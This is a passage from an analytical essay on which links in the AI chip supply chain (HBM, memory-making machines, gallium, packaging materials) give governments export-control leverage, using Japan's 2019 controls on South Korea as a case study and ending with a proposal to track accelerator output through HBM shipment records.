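To have this power, a government needs a hub on its territory and also laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running the hub. After 2001 the United States collected large amounts of foreign internet traffic, but it had no legal means of making its internet companies shut other countries out. If the hubs are spread over several countries, their governments have to act together. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many sellers for any one government to control.

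The United States has the laws and the agency it needs to control exports of AI hardware, but many of the supply chain's hubs are in South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

### Five tests

Under this theory, a link gives more leverage when it has few suppliers, when the same government can reach all of them, and when the target would need a long time to replace them. Chipmakers stay with their suppliers because testing a new material or learning to build a machine takes months or years, unlike banks, which stay with SWIFT because they would all have to leave together.

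Physical goods need two more tests, one for stockpiling and one for resale. A chipmaker can stockpile supplies before a ban, whereas a bank can't store up payment messages before it loses access to SWIFT. A banned buyer can also get chips and metals through a reseller.

The last test is how much the seller loses by refusing to supply a product. In older theories of trade, buyers and sellers usually depend on each other, which makes threats to cut off supply less credible. A company that gets half its revenue from a country will lobby hard against a ban on selling there.

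Two of the tests, replacement time and stockpiling, combine into a simple calculation:

months of shortage = months needed to replace the supply − months covered by stocks

Suppose a factory uses 100 units of a material a month, has six months' supply in stock and needs two years to develop a substitute. A ban leaves it short for 18 months. If smugglers deliver 20 units a month, its stock lasts a little longer, and it is then short by 80 units a month instead of 100.

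### The links compared

The table applies the tests as things stood in late 2026. The ratings are rough.

| Link | Who could withhold it from whom | Concentration | Time to replace | Stockpiling | Diversion | Cost to the withholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | South Korea and the US, from China | Very high | 3–4 years from the 2024 ban | Easy | Possible but expensive | Very low |
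| Memory-making machines | The US, Japan and the Netherlands, from China | High | A few years for simpler types, longer for lithography | Possible with enough cash | Hard | High |
| Servicing of those machines | The same | High | Years | Parts only | Hard for engineers, easier for parts | Moderate |
| Conventional DRAM | South Korea and the US, from China | High | Several years for full replacement | Easy | Very easy | Low |
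| Simple power devices | China, from foreign manufacturers | Moderate, but high for some parts | Weeks to months in servers, longer in cars | Very easy | Easy | Little revenue, but customers leave |
| Silicon carbide and gallium nitride devices | Europe, the US, Japan and China, from one another | Moderate | 6–12 months | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Low for AI parts, high for car parts |
| Gallium | China, from everyone else | Extremely high | 2 years or more | Very easy | Fairly easy | Very low |
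| Packaging machines and materials | Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, from China | High for some items | 1–5 years | Hard for chemicals that spoil | Hard for machines | Moderate |

HBM gives the most leverage in the short term. Stockpiled HBM met Huawei's needs for roughly the first year and a half of the ban. If Chinese factories can supply enough HBM sometime in 2028, the ban will have caused about two years of shortage. Better yields at CXMT would shorten the shortage, and tighter controls on its machines would lengthen it.

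A ban on new machines would take longer to have an effect than a ban on servicing, but the effect would last longer. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, so a ban on new machines would have little effect on its HBM output before then. A ban on servicing would act sooner, because CXMT can stockpile spare parts but not visits from engineers who know how to realign a lithography machine. It would also cost toolmakers less, since they earn less from servicing than from new machines. The main uncertainty is how much of this work China's own technicians can do, since they have had years to learn from the foreign engineers.

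Conventional DRAM makes a poor target for export controls, which is why its rating looks inconsistent with its concentration. Three companies make most of it, as with HBM, but distributors everywhere hold it, and a chip meant for a laptop in Poland works equally well in a server in Shenzhen. To keep it from China, governments would have to police millions of ordinary sales. China also has a large DRAM producer of its own. The concentration does give South Korea considerable economic weight.

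China's share of gallium is higher than any other country's share of any link in the table, but a maker of power chips can store a year's supply in a drum, which weakens China's leverage.

### Packaging machines and materials

Packaging scores well on concentration because a few companies specialise in single steps. Disco of Japan makes most of the machines that thin and cut wafers. South Korea's Hanmi is a leading maker of the machines that join HBM dies with heat and pressure, and the Dutch company Besi leads in hybrid bonding machines for separate dies. Ajinomoto of Japan makes nearly all of the insulating film in the boards beneath advanced processors.

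The December 2024 rules left out hybrid bonding machines. AI Frontiers proposes adding them, along with machines that check the alignment of each layer and machines that cut dies apart with plasma instead of a saw. The annual defence bill before Congress would cover advanced die-bonding machines. A ban on hybrid bonding machines would have little effect on CXMT's current HBM, which doesn't need them. It would matter for later generations, though YMTC has bonded whole wafers for years and could help other Chinese companies get around the ban.

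Materials may give more leverage than machines because many of them are hard to stockpile, which leaves buyers little time to find a substitute if supply is cut off. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, usually has a shelf life of a year or less. Moulding compounds for HBM need cold storage and also expire. Hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers, is toxic and corrosive, so few factories want to store a lot of it. Japanese companies supply most of these specialised chemicals, and in 2019 Japan restricted exports of three of them.

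### How scarcity changes leverage

During a shortage, a seller whose factories are full loses little by refusing one customer, because others are waiting. This is why the HBM ban costs the Korean memory makers almost nothing. But a toolmaker with spare capacity could supply the banned customer as well as the others, so a ban costs it the whole sale even in a boom.

The memory boom is also reducing the cost of export controls to toolmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new factories in South Korea over the coming years, according to CSIS. Equipment orders for these factories would make it easier for Japan or the Netherlands to accept tighter controls. But China accounts for about 45% of revenue at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, according to AI Frontiers. To make up for losing all of it, the company would have to raise its sales everywhere else by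 82% (45 ÷ 55).

Scarcity also makes a ban hurt the target more, because other sellers have nothing to spare. But it raises the price of whatever the target can make itself, and that extra revenue eventually pays for a substitute. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about $19,000 per wafer of capacity. At the yields analysts assume, a wafer of its HBM gives about 15 working stacks, so HBM brings in more than conventional DRAM if a stack sells for more than about $1,250, before the extra cost of stacking.

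Smuggled HBM3E sold for less than $1,250 a stack in China in late 2025, but a year later one broker was asking $4,000. CXMT's stacks are slower, and nobody would pay that much for millions of them, but Chinese chip designers would have to offer only a third of that price to make HBM worthwhile for CXMT. The DRAM shortage discourages CXMT from making HBM, but the HBM shortage inside China encourages it and may have become the stronger influence by late 2026.

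Retaliation does more damage when stocks are low. If export licences take three months, a chipmaker with four months of material in store loses no production, while one with a single month's supply loses two months of production. South Korea's suppliers were close to the latter case in June 2026. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock*, reports that the 106-day war between the United States and Iran had run down their stocks of speciality gases and other chemicals.

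The supply of some of those chemicals depends on China. Memory makers use tungsten hexafluoride, a gas, to fill tiny holes and trenches with metal. *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026) reports that demand for the gas rose as factories expanded in 2026, while Chinese export controls drove up the price of tungsten. China could therefore raise costs for every large memory maker outside the country without stopping exports. Neither account reports a factory stopping, so the shortage of materials was still a risk and not yet a cause of lost memory output.

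### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film used mainly in displays. Japanese sellers could previously use one licence for many shipments, but from July 4 they needed one for each contract. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) reports that companies feared a wait of three months or more.

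Japan said South Korea had been careless about re-exporting goods with possible military uses. Most observers linked the controls to a dispute over Korean rulings that Japanese companies must compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War.

The chemicals seemed to give Japan a lot of leverage for their price. In 2018 South Korea imported $73 million of hydrogen fluoride and $398 million of photoresist from Japan, and exported about $127 billion of semiconductors. Japan supplied 88% of South Korea's imported photoresist but only 32% of its imported hydrogen fluoride. China supplied 63% of the imported hydrogen fluoride, though much of that was probably less pure.

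*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates how the controls affected this trade. Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of each restricted chemical to South Korea with its exports of the same chemical to other countries and of similar products to South Korea. This separates the effect of the controls from market-wide changes. They then repeated the calculation 1,000 times on products and countries that Japan had not restricted, to see how often a change of the same size occurred by chance.

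| Trade flow | Estimated effect in the third quarter of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride from Japan to South Korea | −96.8% |
| Photoresist from Japan to South Korea | Little change |
| Photoresist from Belgium to South Korea | +947.5% |
| Fluorinated polyimide from Japan to South Korea | Little change |

Photoresist imports from Japan held up because the controls covered only the type used with extreme ultraviolet light, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. That type costs about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, so when Samsung began buying it from a Belgian factory, the average price of Belgian photoresist rose much more than the quantity. The value of imports from Belgium rose by more than 900%, but from a base of under $4 million in 2018. The factory was a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese company, so South Korea still depended on a Japanese supplier even though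 it had found a way around Japanese law.

#### Did memory production fall?

Japan's export controls did not stop South Korea's memory factories. A year later, Kim, Park and Moon's *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization... Dependence Remains High* found that fears of an immediate halt had been unfounded. Japan had begun approving some shipments in August 2019, and TrendForce's *Korean DRAM Suppliers’ Material Shortage Crisis Is Diffused as Japan Approves Export* (2019) treated the danger to DRAM as over by August 23.

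South Korean semiconductor exports fell in the last quarter of 2019, but Makioka and Zhang consider the evidence inconclusive because world demand for memory was weak. They also found that imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands briefly fell by 98.6%, and suggest that Korean companies postponed deliveries because they lacked the chemicals to use with the machines. The memory slump explains the drop at least as well, since chipmakers buy few machines in a slump. One machine can cost over $100 million, so a quarter without deliveries can look like a collapse in imports.

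The slump also limits what we can conclude about 2026 from this case. Memory makers had chips in stock in 2019, so they could have lost some production without disappointing many customers. The same interruption in 2026 would have removed memory that buyers were waiting for.

#### What South Korea replaced

South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride quickly. Japan's share of South Korea's imports of the chemical fell from 43.9% to 12.3% within a year, according to Kim and colleagues. Their starting figure is higher than the 32% for 2018, probably because it covers a different period. South Korean companies bought more from Taiwan and the United States, and in January 2020 South Korea's industry ministry announced that the domestic firm Soulbrain could mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride. Samsung was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production by that September.

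Sales never returned to their old level. When the memory market recovered in 2021, South Korea bought $11.1 million of semiconductor-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan, according to Jeong's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. That was about 15% of what it spent on all grades of Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018.

Photoresist proved much harder to replace. South Korea's imports of it from Japan rose by 33.8% in the first five months of 2020. SemiMedia (2025) reports that the country's reliance on Japanese photoresist fell from 93.2% in 2018 to 65.4% in 2024, a drop of less than a third after six years of government support.

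In August 2019 the South Korean government promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to develop 100 materials, parts and machines at home. Combined sales at four of the affected Japanese chemical makers fell by about 2% to 3% a year in 2019 and 2020 and by 10.3% in 2021, while sales at their South Korean subsidiaries grew. Makioka and Zhang call this only suggestive evidence that the controls hurt Japanese companies, since the sample is small and the pandemic began in the middle of the period. But Goodman and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that the controls would give Korean chipmakers a reason to buy less from Japan.

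Japan ended the restrictions in March 2023 and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials*. Earlier that month, Seoul had offered to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation, without requiring Japanese companies to pay. Japan got much of what it wanted, but only after South Korea elected a president who favoured better relations. The controls had produced no concession in the nearly three years before that election.

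South Korea also replaced one dependence with another. About 90% of the raw hydrogen fluoride that its materials companies purify now comes from China, according to a Korean report cited in *AI驱动半导体制造升级 巨头抢购电子级氢氟酸 部分供货商年内已涨价三成* (宋, 2026). In mid-2026 TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix were competing for the purest grades, and some suppliers had raised prices by 20% to 30%. China could now interrupt the supply one step earlier in the chain, where the buyer is a small chemical company instead of Samsung.

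### Whose leverage is it?

Washington uses South Korean memory and Dutch and Japanese machines to put pressure on China. It can do this because its allies' factories rely on American parts, software and machines. ASML, for example, depends on a Californian subsidiary for its light sources. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington legal power over foreign products made with American technology, so it could ban Samsung's HBM sales to China without South Korea passing a law.

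Controlling chipmaking machines requires more cooperation from allies, because Japan and the Netherlands are exempt from the newest American equipment rules and apply their own. AI Frontiers points out that their informal agreements with Washington still allow them to sell older immersion lithography machines to China. Chinese factories can use these machines to print fine patterns in several passes, although this is slower and causes more defects. Germany, whose companies supply parts for chipmaking machines, had resisted joining the controls as of December 2024, according to Rhodium Group.

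Japan shows why Farrell and Newman treat a country's laws as a separate condition. It has some of the most important suppliers, but its export law gives the government less power than the US government has to single out one foreign company, such as CXMT. There is also little sign that Japan wants to stop sales to CXMT. AI Frontiers attributes the company's absence from the US Entity List largely to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron.

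South Korea has the strongest position in memory. Samsung and SK Hynix together took 67% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Micron, the only American maker, produces less than 2% of its memory in the United States and hopes to reach 10% in the next decade, according to CSIS. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, American data-centre construction would soon slow. Seoul has no reason to do this to an ally that protects it and buys its best products, but American officials negotiating over tariffs or factories in China know how much their companies need Korean memory. In 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno urged the Commerce Department to press all three makers to meet American demand first. The makers have warned that intervention could "distort" the market.

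The United States can hurt South Korea too, because the Korean plants in China need American licences every year. Both governments would lose from a serious dispute, which probably makes South Korea more likely to bargain over the details of controls than to refuse them.

Farrell and Newman expected the United States to lose its power over networks mainly if allies decided it was abusing that power. European and Asian suppliers could then redesign their products to avoid American parts. This would take many years for lithography, and no ally is close to attempting it. A more immediate risk is that allies enforce the controls slowly or only in part, which would harm them much less than an open break and be harder for Washington to punish.

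### Do controls on memory and machines defeat themselves?

An AI Frontiers article argues that memory is a good target for controls because AI processors need it, few companies make it and China is years behind. The article favours a ban on servicing Dutch lithography machines in China. On this view, the main problem is gaps in the rules, and closing them would keep China short of accelerators.

Critics answer that each control creates a market for Chinese suppliers. A Chinese memory maker that can buy the best foreign etching machine has little reason to struggle with a domestic one, but after a ban it has no choice. The domestic toolmaker then gets revenue and, more usefully, a factory in which to find and fix its machines' faults. Farrell and Newman describe an early case in which Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on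 foreign chips.

Rhodium Group, which thinks the controls have sped up China's push for self-sufficiency, found that combined sales at the five largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters up to late 2024. Naura's revenue passed $1 billion in two of the last four. This growth is consistent with Rhodium's view but doesn't prove it, because Chinese factories were buying record numbers of foreign machines in those years. If a factory doubles its spending and keeps giving domestic suppliers 15% of its orders, their sales double without them replacing any foreign supplier. Beijing was also paying for self-sufficiency before the controls began.

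South Korea's experience suggests that an export ban may gain many years if the target cannot make the product, but if the target almost can, the ban gains little time and the seller loses a market. When Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride, other countries already made it and South Korean companies nearly could. No factory stopped, and Japan lost most of its sales to South Korea. Japan's position in photoresist weakened much more slowly. Etching and cleaning machines seem closer to hydrogen fluoride, because China already has capable suppliers. Advanced lithography is harder to replace than photoresist was.

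Threatening controls can also reduce leverage, because it gives the other side time to prepare. The United States signaled controls for nine months, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix are reportedly replacing some Chinese machines and materials because they expect tighter US controls (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*). If they succeed, China will have less to withhold from them, whether or not Washington issues the rules.

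Much of the remaining disagreement is about which period matters most. Suppose a servicing ban cuts Chinese memory output for three years but gives China a complete set of domestic machines five years earlier than otherwise. People who expect the next three years of AI development to matter most would accept that exchange, while those who expect a rivalry lasting decades would refuse it, because the United States and its allies would lose both the market and their leverage once China had the machines. The speed of AI progress in 2026 supports giving more weight to the next three years, but nobody knows how large either effect would be.

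### Counting HBM to track computing power

Governments could also use HBM for monitoring, the other purpose that Farrell and Newman describe. Three companies make nearly all HBM, and most leading accelerators use it. If those companies reported their shipments by customer, a government could estimate global accelerator production without inspecting data centres.

Suppose memory makers shipped 40 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a year and packaging plants ruined 5% of them. The remaining 38 million would supply 4.75 million accelerators with eight stacks each, or 6.3 million with six. Records of who bought the stacks would narrow that range, because the number of stacks in each designer's products is known. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output use similar arithmetic with much poorer data.

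The count of HBM shipments would measure memory more reliably than it would measure computing power, since Nvidia gets far more computing from each gigabyte of HBM than Huawei does. It would also miss Chinese-made HBM and accelerators that use other memory, such as Huawei's 950PR. Shipment records follow the memory only as far as the packaging plant. They could help show that a company had bought far more HBM than its declared products needed, but tracing the finished accelerators would require separate sales records.
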